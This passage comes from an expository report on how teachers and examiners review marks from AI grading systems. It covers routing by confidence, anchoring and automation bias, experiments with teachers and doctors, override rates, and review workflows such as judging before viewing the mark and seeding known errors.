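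Jones and colleagues found this pattern in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, none of which involved marking. Accepting only confident predictions improved average accuracy every time, but it mostly helped the groups for which the models were already accurate. In one task, where a model judged how two sentences were related, holding back half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. In another, where a model identified hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the lowest group fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the model was often most confident when it was wrong about that group.

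The gaps arose mostly because the models were already less accurate for some groups before any cases were held back. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate across groups, holding back uncertain cases helped every group. That training requires developers to know which group each example belongs to.

An exam board can measure coverage and selective risk for each group. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes another check, equal opportunity, which tests whether students who deserve a high mark are equally likely to get one whatever their group. These checks need human marks for a random sample of accepted answers that includes enough students from the smaller groups.

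### Two kinds of marker in one exam

Even if routing treats groups equally, students can object that a person judged some answers and a machine judged others. Exams already use examiners who differ in harshness, but which examiner a student gets is largely a matter of chance. Routing depends on the answer, and conventional answers tend to go to the machine while unusual ones go to a person. If the machine is half a mark harsher than people, students who write conventionally lose half a mark on each answer it marks, and the losses add up over the exam.

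Defenders of routing reply that a teacher who has time to read only 100 of 300 answers properly will usually correct more errors by reading the least certain 100 than by picking 100 at random. On the data mining course, the average error was about three times as large on the answers that CHiL(L)Grader sent to people as on those it accepted. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), people marked low-confidence essays less reliably than usual but still did better than the model, whose weighted kappa was 0.548.

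This reply is persuasive when questions have clear right answers and people would otherwise read only some of the work. It is weaker for essays, where the machine and the person may apply different standards. Experts can also disagree about the answers the machine is uncertain of. In Burleigh's study, Claude Haiku's average confidence was 0.909 when all three experts agreed and 0.833 when they were split. One person's mark may not be enough for such an answer, so some need two human markers.

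### Keeping the gate and varying the depth of review

Accepting confident marks unseen removes mandatory approval for the students who receive them. An instructor who sets the confidence threshold at 0.9 has approved a rule without knowing which answers will meet it or what marks they will get. That may be reasonable for a weekly quiz, but the instructor can no longer claim that a person approves every mark.

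The alternative is to require approval for every mark but use the machine's confidence to decide how closely someone reviews it. For a high-confidence mark, the reviewer might read the answer once against the rubric, then approve or change the mark. For a medium-confidence mark, they might check each criterion separately. For a low-confidence mark, they could mark the answer themselves before looking at the machine's mark, and ask a colleague if still unsure. Sapkota and Murshed recommend that software flag uncertain, inconsistent and incomplete cases, with the instructor still responsible for every final mark.

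This gives a person a chance to catch errors the machine was confident about, provided that the quick review includes reading the answer. It takes more work than routing. Based on CHiL(L)Grader's results for the data mining course, a teacher would read all 131 answers instead of 85. The teacher could spend less effort on the 46 that the machine was sure about, but a "high confidence" label may lead them to approve those marks without reading the answers.

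## How reviewers respond to a machine's mark

A reviewer who reads every script can still approve wrong marks, because seeing the machine's mark first may change how they judge the work. Only a few experiments have tested this with teachers. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and from office tasks in which people check a computer's suggestions.

### Four ways to misjudge a machine's mark

Suppose a machine gives 10 out of 20 to an essay that deserves 14, and the reviewer would have given it 14 without help.

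Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a number they have already seen. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace the idea to Tversky and Kahneman, who showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. For example, a machine gives 10 to an essay that deserves 14. An anchored reviewer sees that the essay is better than a 10, but raises the mark only to 12. The log then shows a change, which looks like careful review, but the result is still two marks too low.

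Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias approves the machine's mark of 10 even though the essay's argument clearly deserves more. The bias can also make a reviewer overlook a missing page because the software did not flag it.

Distrust of algorithms, called algorithm aversion, has the opposite effect. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it predicted outcomes better than people did. A reviewer who has just seen the machine make a silly error may start changing marks that were right.

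The fourth problem is loss of attention. People watching for a rare signal are more likely to miss it the rarer it is and the longer they watch, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). A reviewer might catch a wrong mark of 10 on the fifth script of the evening but miss the same error on the eightieth.

| Response | What happens to the wrong 10 | What happens to correct marks | Likely pattern in the log |
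|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The reviewer raises it part of the way | The reviewer mostly keeps them | Many changes that are too small |
| Automation bias | The reviewer approves it | The reviewer keeps them | Few changes, even to marks the work contradicts |
| Algorithm aversion | The reviewer changes it | The reviewer changes some of them too | More changes after an obvious error |
| Loss of attention | The reviewer approves it if it comes late | The reviewer keeps them | Fewer changes as the session goes on |

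One reviewer can show several of these responses in the same evening, so a log alone rarely identifies the cause.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 teachers in regular day schools across Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with five answer elements and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise stated which elements were correct. The teacher entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

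The researchers randomly told teachers that the suggested mark of 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. They also randomly varied the number of correct elements. With four correct, the fair mark was 8, so the suggestion was three marks too harsh. With one correct, the fair mark was 2, so the suggestion was three marks too lenient.

For each teacher i, the outcome was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

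Grading fairness gapᵢ = |teacher's markᵢ − fair markᵢ|

A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

When the suggestion was too harsh, the average gap was 1.386 marks with the colleague label and 1.586 with the AI label. The raw difference is 0.20 marks, or about 14% of the smaller gap. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for factors including the teachers' subject, county, age, education, experience and usual leniency. The regression estimate for the AI label's effect is 0.302 marks, which is 22% of 1.386. Both figures are legitimate, because random assignment makes the raw comparison fair and adjustment can make the estimate more precise. But the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted effect runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 marks out of 10, so its size is uncertain.

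When the suggestion was too lenient, the average gap was 1.942 with the colleague label and 1.818 with the AI label. The adjusted difference was −0.12 and could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval, from about −0.6 to 0.4, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on whether the suggestion was too harsh or too lenient.

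These figures also show that teachers corrected lenient marks less completely than harsh ones, whichever label they saw. They may dislike giving a student a mark as low as 2 out of 10. Teachers who must approve machine marks might therefore let overgenerous ones through at least as often as harsh ones, even if they treat the machine no differently from a colleague.

Whether a machine's mark is too harsh or too generous may matter to teachers, because the two errors mean different things to them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, members of the public did a simulated medical task and followed the AI equally whether it raised false alarms or missed cases. The researchers suggest that, unlike doctors, these participants may not have seen one kind of error as worse than the other.

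### Why the AI label made a difference

After marking, the teachers rated whoever had suggested the 5 on intent, ability, responsibility and fairness, and on how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much the AI label changed each perception and how strongly that perception was associated with a larger gap. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of the label's influence that seems to pass through that perception.

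For harsh marks, the indirect effect was 0.218 through perceived ability and 0.143 through perceived responsibility, or 73% and 47% of the total effect. These shares add to more than 100% because the perceptions overlap. The other three indirect effects could have been due to chance. For lenient marks, all five indirect effects were negative, from −0.138 to −0.302. The researchers conclude that teachers let a harsh AI mark stand when they think the AI is competent and accountable, and correct a lenient one because they think less of the AI than of a colleague.

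The explanation for harsh marks is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. Teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both scenarios, though the difference was smaller in the harsh one. If the AI label lowered the ability rating, the indirect effect could be positive only if lower ratings went with larger gaps. Teachers who thought the AI less able would then have left its harsh mark closer to 5, which is the opposite of what the explanation proposes.

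The order of the questions is also a problem, because teachers gave their ratings after marking the work. Someone who had left the 5 in place might then have described its source as competent to justify that decision. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation results suggestive.

The label had a clearer effect on some teachers than on others. When marks were harsh, it widened the gap by 0.463 for teachers under 51, 0.442 for those with a postgraduate degree, 0.533 for humanities teachers and 0.486 for those most confident with technology. For older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been zero. The confidence intervals of some of these groups overlap, so the experiment does not firmly establish that the label affected them differently.

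Few of the teachers were enthusiastic about machine marking. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. General doubts about AI evidently do not stop people from giving weight to a particular mark it produces.

### What the Greek experiment leaves open

The correct mark was unusually easy to find, because a teacher using the list only had to count the correct elements and multiply by two. This makes the remaining gaps striking, but the task was also unlike reviewing an essay, where the reviewer has to decide what deserves credit. The researchers note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could lead teachers either to rely more on the machine or to judge more independently.

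Each teacher also marked only one exercise, for an imaginary student, in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. Teachers might check more carefully when marking their own students' work, but perhaps not if they had 90 essays to finish in an evening.

The experiment's most important omission is a group that marked the same work with no suggested mark. Without one, it measures only the difference between the two labels. Suppose teachers working alone would have had an average gap of 0.4 on the exercise worth 8. Showing them a 5 labelled as a colleague's would then have added about 1.0 to the gap, and labelling it as the AI's would have added a further 0.2 to 0.3. Most of the harm would come from showing any wrong mark, and changing the label would do little to prevent it. But if teachers working alone would have had a gap of 1.3, perhaps because they think some elements deserve more credit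 than others, the suggestion itself would have had almost no effect.

Two registered trials include the missing group, teachers who mark without AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to recruit 1,500 teachers and give a third of them no AI mark, a third an AI mark, and a third an AI mark with a short explanation. Some of the AI marks would be wrong, so the trial could show whether an explanation helps teachers reject bad marks without rejecting good ones. *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) planned for 3,000 teachers to mark real handwritten work, a third without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. The first trial was due to end in January 2026 and the second in July 2026, but neither registry entry contains results.

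### Experts before and after seeing a suggestion

Researchers in other fields have compared people's judgements with and without a machine's advice. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

If a teacher would give an essay 14, sees a machine mark of 10 and settles on 12, the weight given to the machine's advice is (12 − 14) / (10 − 14) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of family doctors who moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk.

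In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown.

The AI's estimates made the experts more accurate on average. Their average error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55.

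The results look worse for a decision with a cut-off. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. The experts switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 judgements. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38, or 7% of all judgements, introduced one. Machine marks could likewise bring teachers closer to the fair mark on average but move more students to the wrong side of a pass mark than to the right one.

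Experts went from right to wrong 19 times out of 280 both with and without the countdown. But their average error in those cases was 27.79 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.42 without it. Across all images, the weight experts gave the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown. Hurried reviewers may therefore make bigger mistakes without making more of them, although 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure.

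Estimating a percentage by eye is like choosing an essay mark within a level, because in both tasks a skilled person turns an impression into a number. The comparison is weaker because essay markers have a written rubric, and their time pressure usually comes from the number of scripts they have to mark rather than a ten-second limit. No group of experts repeated the task without AI, so some of the switches may be ordinary inconsistency between two attempts.

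The 7% also understates the risk when the machine is wrong, because it is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes a mammogram-reading experiment in which accuracy was roughly 80% when the computer's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced. The more experienced experts in the pathology experiment also relied less on the AI. A new teaching assistant may therefore be a weaker check on a machine than a senior examiner, even if both read every script.

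### When a suggestion improves the mark

Machine marks can also improve human marking. In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, expert markers had an average weighted kappa of 0.7117 on their own and 0.7734 when they saw a language model's marks and explanations. The assisted experts also outperformed the marking system alone, which reached 0.7302. Novices with the same help improved significantly to 0.6609, which was not significantly different from the unaided experts' result.

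Anchoring on a machine's mark can make a teacher's marks more accurate, largely because averaging two marks partly cancels many of their errors. Suppose a teacher's marks out of 20 are typically two marks away from the fair mark, sometimes above and sometimes below. A machine's marks scatter just as widely around the fair mark, but its errors are unrelated to the teacher's. If the teacher moves halfway towards each machine mark, the typical error (the root mean square) falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.4.

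Now suppose the machine is also two marks too harsh on every essay. If the teacher still moves halfway, the typical error is:

√(0.5² × 2² + 0.5² × 2² + 0.5² × 2²) = √3 ≈ 1.7

The three terms come from the teacher's scatter, the machine's scatter and the machine's harshness. The result is still better than the teacher's 2 alone, so the machine would appear to help in a study that measured only average accuracy. But the class loses an average of one mark per essay that an unaided teacher would not have taken away. The harsh prompts and squeezed scales described earlier produce shared errors like this.

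Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement between reviewers may overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestion. If the fair mark for an essay is 15, two teachers who would have given it 13 and 16 might instead give it 12 and 13 after seeing a machine mark of 10. They would agree more closely, but each would be further from the fair mark.

### When changing a mark takes more effort

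At many approval gates, accepting a mark takes one click, while changing it means choosing a new mark and rewriting the comment. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of such extra work with 2,784 online workers in the United States. The workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

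Half the workers only had to say that a figure was wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. They therefore missed more errors, but their overall accuracy was similar, at 68% compared with 66%. A school that makes teachers justify every change might likewise see fewer changes to both wrong and correct marks.

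Some errors were much easier to catch than others. Workers corrected 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to see that a figure was wrong, they caught only 31%. In marking, the first two kinds resemble an addition slip and a mark entered under the wrong question, and the third resembles a misapplied rubric. Teachers should catch more errors of the third kind than online workers because they know their subject, but language models also make this kind of error often.

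The first three figures were wrong for half the workers and correct for the rest, but this made no clear difference to how the workers treated the next seven. Early mistakes therefore do not always produce the distrust that Dietvorst and colleagues found. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference either, perhaps because it was only £0.75.

Workers who had told the researchers beforehand that they were sceptical of AI were more accurate. They caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. This fits the Greek finding about technologically confident teachers, but these attitudes were not assigned at random, so it does not follow that making a teacher more sceptical would make them a better reviewer.

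The experiment provides little evidence about long reviewing sessions. It covered only ten tables, and four of the last seven figures were wrong, an error rate that would soon lead people to stop using a machine marker.

### Rare errors and a machine that is usually right

An accurate machine marker makes it hard for its reviewer to stay alert. If 2% of marks are wrong, a teacher will find about one error in every 50 essays. In a class of 30, the chance of no errors is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A teacher who approves the whole class without reading anything will therefore be right about every student more often than not, and may learn of the exceptions only if someone complains, so the teacher comes to see reading the essays as a waste of time.

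Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when a machine that has been working well starts to fail. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students (more than a third were students) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. Its advice was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

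The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They rejected some of the bad advice, since following all of it would have reduced their accuracy to zero in the last block. But half of them had classified each sound before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall. From the second block onwards, the physicians were less accurate with the AI than in those unaided answers.

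Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Among those who first answered on their own, confidence in those answers dropped sooner than trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the machine. A teacher who keeps finding the machine's marks too low could similarly conclude that their own standards have slipped.

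In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, so the physicians made its results worse when it was working well. Similarly, a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can make a set of marks worse by changing correct ones.

The experiment resembles a model update that suddenly makes a machine marker unreliable, though most real faults would be subtler than advice that is always wrong. It is less informative about a teacher looking for one bad mark in 50, because the physicians heard only ten sounds while the AI was at its best, and the advice on one of those was already wrong. The Greek teachers never saw a correct suggestion. None of these experiments measures how many wrong marks a teacher catches in a long run of right ones, which is the usual situation at an approval gate.

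### What an override rate can show

The override rate, the share of machine marks that reviewers change, is easy to calculate from a platform's records. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 2.91% for Studitory, an Australian website where students prepare for university entrance exams. Its language-model marker processed 3,166 answers between 31 January and 7 March 2026, and people overrode 92 of the marks. Nobody recorded a reason for any of the changes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged mark need not mean agreement. These were also practice answers, so people had less reason to correct a mark than in a course that counts towards a qualification.

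*CoGrader* (2025), which shares its name with the commercial marking tool, studied a research system for marking project reports. By contrast, instructors using this system changed or overrode an average of 64.09% of the AI's scores and comments. This figure would include edits that improved a comment's wording but left the score unchanged. The instructors knew they were in a study, and all said they had reviewed nearly every suggested comment.

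Neither rate shows how well people reviewed the marks. If e is the share of machine marks that are wrong, d the share of those that the reviewer changes, and f the share of correct marks that the reviewer changes, then:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Very different combinations can give the same override rate. The three sets of 1,000 marks below each have a rate of 3%. They assume that whenever a reviewer changes a wrong mark, the new mark is right.

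| | Wrong machine marks | Wrong marks corrected | Correct marks made wrong | Wrong marks after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, careful reviewer | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor machine, inattentive reviewer | 150 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| Good machine, distrustful reviewer | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

The third reviewer leaves the marks worse than the machine did. Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, found a possible case of this when professors at a Brazilian medical school sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. The AI had matched an expert's classification on 95% of a separate set of questions. When professors rejected its advice, their answer was right a median of 29.4% of the time. The study had four professors, and the figure seems to be based on about 20 decisions, so it shows that overrides can add errors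 but not how often they do.

Reviewers can also side with either the human or the machine when their marks differ. In a study of handwritten graphics exams, AlGhamdi reviewed 19 differences of at least half a mark between the lecturer and Claude. AlGhamdi changed the lecturer's mark to Claude's in eight cases and overrode Claude's mark in seven, while the other four had different outcomes. The lecturer had sometimes missed partial credit in an unclear answer, and most of Claude's overridden marks came from the keyword problem described earlier.

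Xu and colleagues describe an economics answer that a tutor praised as a model response and gave 4 out of 4, while the machine gave it 1. The question asked students to "discuss" a problem. The developers had set the machine to require arguments on both sides, although the official guidance also allows arguments on only one side. An override would have corrected that student's mark but not the setting, and the log would have shown only one change, without a reason.

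## Workflow designs that make review more thorough

Schools and exam boards can change a review workflow in several ways to help reviewers catch more wrong marks. Researchers have tested few of these changes on marking itself, so much of the case for them comes from studies of other tasks or from reasoning about how reviewers make mistakes.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
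|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the work before seeing the machine mark | Anchoring | A pilot in colleges and universities; experiments on teaching plans, court cases and face matching | Nearly as much time as ordinary marking |
| Hide the mark but show the rubric evidence | Anchoring | Reasoning, and research on explanations in other tasks | Reviewers may read only what the machine picked out |
| Require a written reason | Approval without thought | Experiments on other tasks | Writing time and irritation |
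| Warn reviewers about errors | Too much trust in the machine | Experiments with a simulated medical task | Possible false alarms |
| Plant known errors | Careless review that no log reveals | Long use with examiners, who mark from scratch | Preparing and reviewing extra scripts |
| Limit workload | Tiredness and haste | Research on attention and time pressure | Later results or more staff |
| Add a second reviewer for some marks | Mistaken changes, and small errors that alter a grade | Long use in exam marking | More marking |

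### Judging the work first

Review is more thorough when reviewers judge an essay before seeing the machine's mark. A reviewer who has already decided that an essay deserves 14 will notice that a machine mark of 10 is too low, whereas one who sees the 10 first has to resist its influence while working out what the essay deserves. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) quotes Williamson's warning that "human performance at checking may not equal their performance on the original task", and judging first makes the reviewer do the original task.

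The idea of making people stop and think before they act came from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) calls such devices by their common name, cognitive forcing functions. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with AI, in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who answered before seeing its advice did better than those who saw the advice first, but still followed it too often.

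Agudo's team asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI that rated each defendant's probability of guilt. The rating was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. About half the participants gave their own judgement first, and the rest began by confirming or changing the AI's rating. In this experiment and a second one, wrong ratings reduced accuracy most when people saw them before judging for themselves.

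The later paper *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment in which trainee teachers read scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Judging first helped mainly when the AI's recommendation was wrong. Trainees who saw a wrong recommendation before judging did worse than a group with no AI, while those given a right one did better than that group whether they saw it before or after judging. If the same holds for marking, judging first protects markers against the AI's errors while keeping most of the benefit of its correct recommendations.

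*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this order in live marking. Eleven teaching assistants on a university machine-learning course graded each answer and then, for a random selection of answers, saw an AI draft of the feedback. They gave feedback 10.8 percentage points more often when they had a draft. In interviews, some said they used the drafts to check how they had understood the student's answer. The experiment shows that this order is practical in a real course, but it measured feedback, so it is not evidence that the marks were more accurate.

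Instead of marking everything in full, a reviewer could make a rough judgement before seeing the machine mark. On a 20-mark essay with five levels of four marks each, the reviewer might read the essay and choose the level from 13 to 16 before the software shows the machine mark. A machine mark of 10 would then clearly conflict with the reviewer's judgement. A machine mark of 13 could still lead the reviewer to lower their mark, but by three marks at most if they stay within the chosen level. Only reasoning supports this design, and it saves little reading time. If the software stores the first judgement, staff can also see how far each reviewer moves towards the machine mark, which they cannot learn from an ordinary log.

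Software could also hide the machine mark unless it contradicts the reviewer's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this approach with people deciding whether two faces belonged to the same person. When the AI was wrong, it contradicted people's answers 74.42% of the time, and they kept their correct answer in 83.85% of those cases. When it was right, it contradicted them only 10.62% of the time, and they switched to the correct answer in about 59% of those cases. These figures imply that people switched to a wrong answer in about 12% of all cases where the AI was wrong, and to the correct answer in about 6% of all cases where it was right. Showing advice this way therefore improves accuracy only if the AI is right in more than about two-thirds of cases. People followed the AI less than when they always saw its advice, but their overall performance was not significantly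 different.

### Jisc's pilot in colleges and universities

Jisc, a non-profit that provides digital services to British colleges and universities, ran a year-long pilot of AI in marking and feedback from September 2025. Thirty-eight institutions took part, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. They tried three specialised tools, Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic, and some also built assistants on general models such as ChatGPT. Midway through, ten universities were using Graide and five institutions were using TeacherMatic, according to Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’*. Jisc let the institutions set most of the rules but required a person to oversee all marking and feedback.

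Getting staff to review thoroughly turned out to be hard. In Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop*, its AI specialist Tom Moule describes a worry that staff would glance at the student's work and the AI's feedback and then click "next". He attributes this risk to more than carelessness. The pilot was meant to reduce workload, so staff expected to be able to trust the AI to some extent, and a thorough check seemed to defeat the point of using it.

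Moule reports success with dual marking. The educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback, then comments on the AI's draft. The AI uses the notes and comments to write a second draft. The educator concentrates on how well the work succeeds overall and what stands out in it, while the AI compares it with the criteria and writes detailed feedback. Moule told Times Higher Education that the person should have the role that needs the most expertise (*Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, 2026).

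This division of work suits feedback better than marks. In many rubrics the mark is the sum of the scores for each criterion, so an educator who leaves the criteria to the AI has handed over most of the marking. The AI also writes the second draft from the educator's notes, so that draft will tend to match the educator's view. Only the first draft can serve as a second opinion, and only if the AI wrote it without those notes.

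According to Jisc, Graide looks for patterns that connect features of students' work with comments the educator has already written, without using a large language model. When similar work appears, it suggests one of those comments, and the educator checks that the suggestion matches their earlier judgements. Moule compares this to a master checking an apprentice's work.

An educator can probably judge a suggested comment they wrote themselves more quickly than an unfamiliar paragraph from a language model. But if they misjudged the first answer of a certain kind, Graide may repeat the mistake in its suggestions for similar answers, and the educator may be slow to question a comment they remember writing. The method also needs existing comments to draw on, and an unusual answer may not resemble any earlier one.

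Jisc published its report on the whole pilot on 3 November 2026. *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), by Student Voice AI, which sells survey analysis to universities, summarises the main conclusion. AI was most useful for limited tasks, such as expanding an educator's notes and structuring feedback, with the educator still judging the work. Jisc based its May findings on group sessions, feedback forms and conversations with staff. These are good evidence of what staff found workable, but they cannot show how many wrong marks dual marking caught.

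### Showing the evidence without the mark

Software can hide the machine's mark and show only the evidence it found for each criterion. For a history essay, it might link "uses sources critically" to two sentences in the third paragraph and list nothing under "considers another explanation". The reviewer then has no suggested mark to be influenced by and spends less time searching. Sapkota and Murshed recommend a fuller screen for instructors, with rubric evidence, a detailed rationale, the model's confidence, possible alternative scores and flags for audit. Showing two or three possible marks might influence the reviewer less than showing one, though that is a guess.

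The form of the evidence seems to matter. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people trust an AI more whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped them accept its correct suggestions and reject the incorrect ones. In another study it covers, explanations prevented blind acceptance only when they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. *Who Does What?* (2026) found that language models write explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions, often in similar words. A fluent paragraph on why an essay shows "limited analysis" is therefore a poor basis for approving the mark. A quotation from the essay is more useful because the reviewer can find it and judge it in context.

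When the machine quotes passages as evidence, reviewers may read only those passages. If the machine missed a page, it will have quoted nothing from it, and the reviewer may not notice the omission. The software could show the full script with the quoted passages highlighted, and list any pages from which the machine took no evidence.

### Requiring a written reason

A reviewer who has to explain a mark must find something in the work to support it. On many platforms, only reviewers who disagree with the machine have to do this. *OASIS* (2026) describes a marking platform on which reviewers can accept high-confidence marks in bulk, while overrides come with a comment explaining the disagreement. These comments help developers, who could not tell why people had changed marks on Studitory because the overrides there were unexplained. But the extra work falls on the reviewer who spots an error.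 In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to supply a correction.

A fairer rule would require a short reason for every mark, changed or not. For an approved 14, the reviewer might write "compares two causes but never weighs them". Research on other tasks gives this idea mixed support. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. However, people tended to find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions made people think more critically about the AI's advice, but people still tended to follow it when it was wrong. *Who Does What?* cites findings that forcing functions can worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert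 fatigue" among doctors.

If a reviewer spends one minute writing a reason for each mark, 200 essays take more than three hours. Tired reviewers will start to write "agree with AI" or paste in the machine's justification. Software can block identical text but not a lazy paraphrase. A school could instead ask for reasons on a random tenth of the approved marks, and only after the reviewer has read the essay and chosen a mark. Reviewers would have to be ready to justify any mark but would write far fewer reasons.

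### Warning reviewers about errors

A warning that the machine makes mistakes is easy to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute tested such warnings in three experiments on classifying images rather than marking. University students and members of the public classified pictures of tissue as affected or unaffected by an invented disease, depending on which of two cell colours was more common. An AI made suggestions for the first 60 pictures but not for the last 25. It was always wrong about one kind of picture, in which the colours were split 60 to 40, and right about all the others.

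The table gives the share of wrong answers on the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | People | First 60 pictures | Last 25 pictures, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told that 20% of suggestions were wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told that 80% of suggestions were correct | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told neither | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
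| 2 | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 78 | 4% | 6% |

Warnings reduced errors in the first two experiments. In the third, which had the most participants, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving suggestions, and both groups with AI did far worse than the people who worked alone. The warning seemed to help only after the suggestions stopped. This result gives little support for relying on warnings at an approval gate, where the reviewer can usually see the machine's mark.

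In the first experiment, the group that was told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that 22.3% of its suggestions had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7%, so they roughly knew how often the AI failed and followed it anyway. Reviewers may need to know where an AI fails as well as how often. For instance, staff could warn them that a model gives credit for keywords on diagram questions or deducts too much in the last part of a proof.

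Specific warnings might also produce false alarms. An Open University project with 43 markers and 944 scripts trained markers to recognise AI-written answers. FE News' *Five years of the Assessment Innovation Fund* reports that the training helped them detect more of these answers but also made them suspect more genuine students. Reviewers warned about undeserved keyword credit could similarly deduct marks that students had earned.

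### Seeding the queue with known errors

Exam boards in England already monitor examiners with seeded scripts, which the examiners mark from scratch. A seed for someone reviewing machine marks needs a script with an agreed correct mark, a wrong machine mark, and a plausible justification for the wrong mark.

If a board adds 20 scripts with seeded errors to a queue of 1,000 real scripts and the reviewer corrects 14 of them, the estimated detection rate is 70%. With so few seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the reviewer may be missing between one error in eight and more than half. If the reviewer had caught 70 seeds out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 79%. At the 5% seeding rate typical for examiners, however, 100 seeds require a queue of 2,000 scripts. A teacher with 30 essays would see only one or two seeds, too few to measure that teacher's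 detection rate, though a large department could pool the results from all its reviewers.

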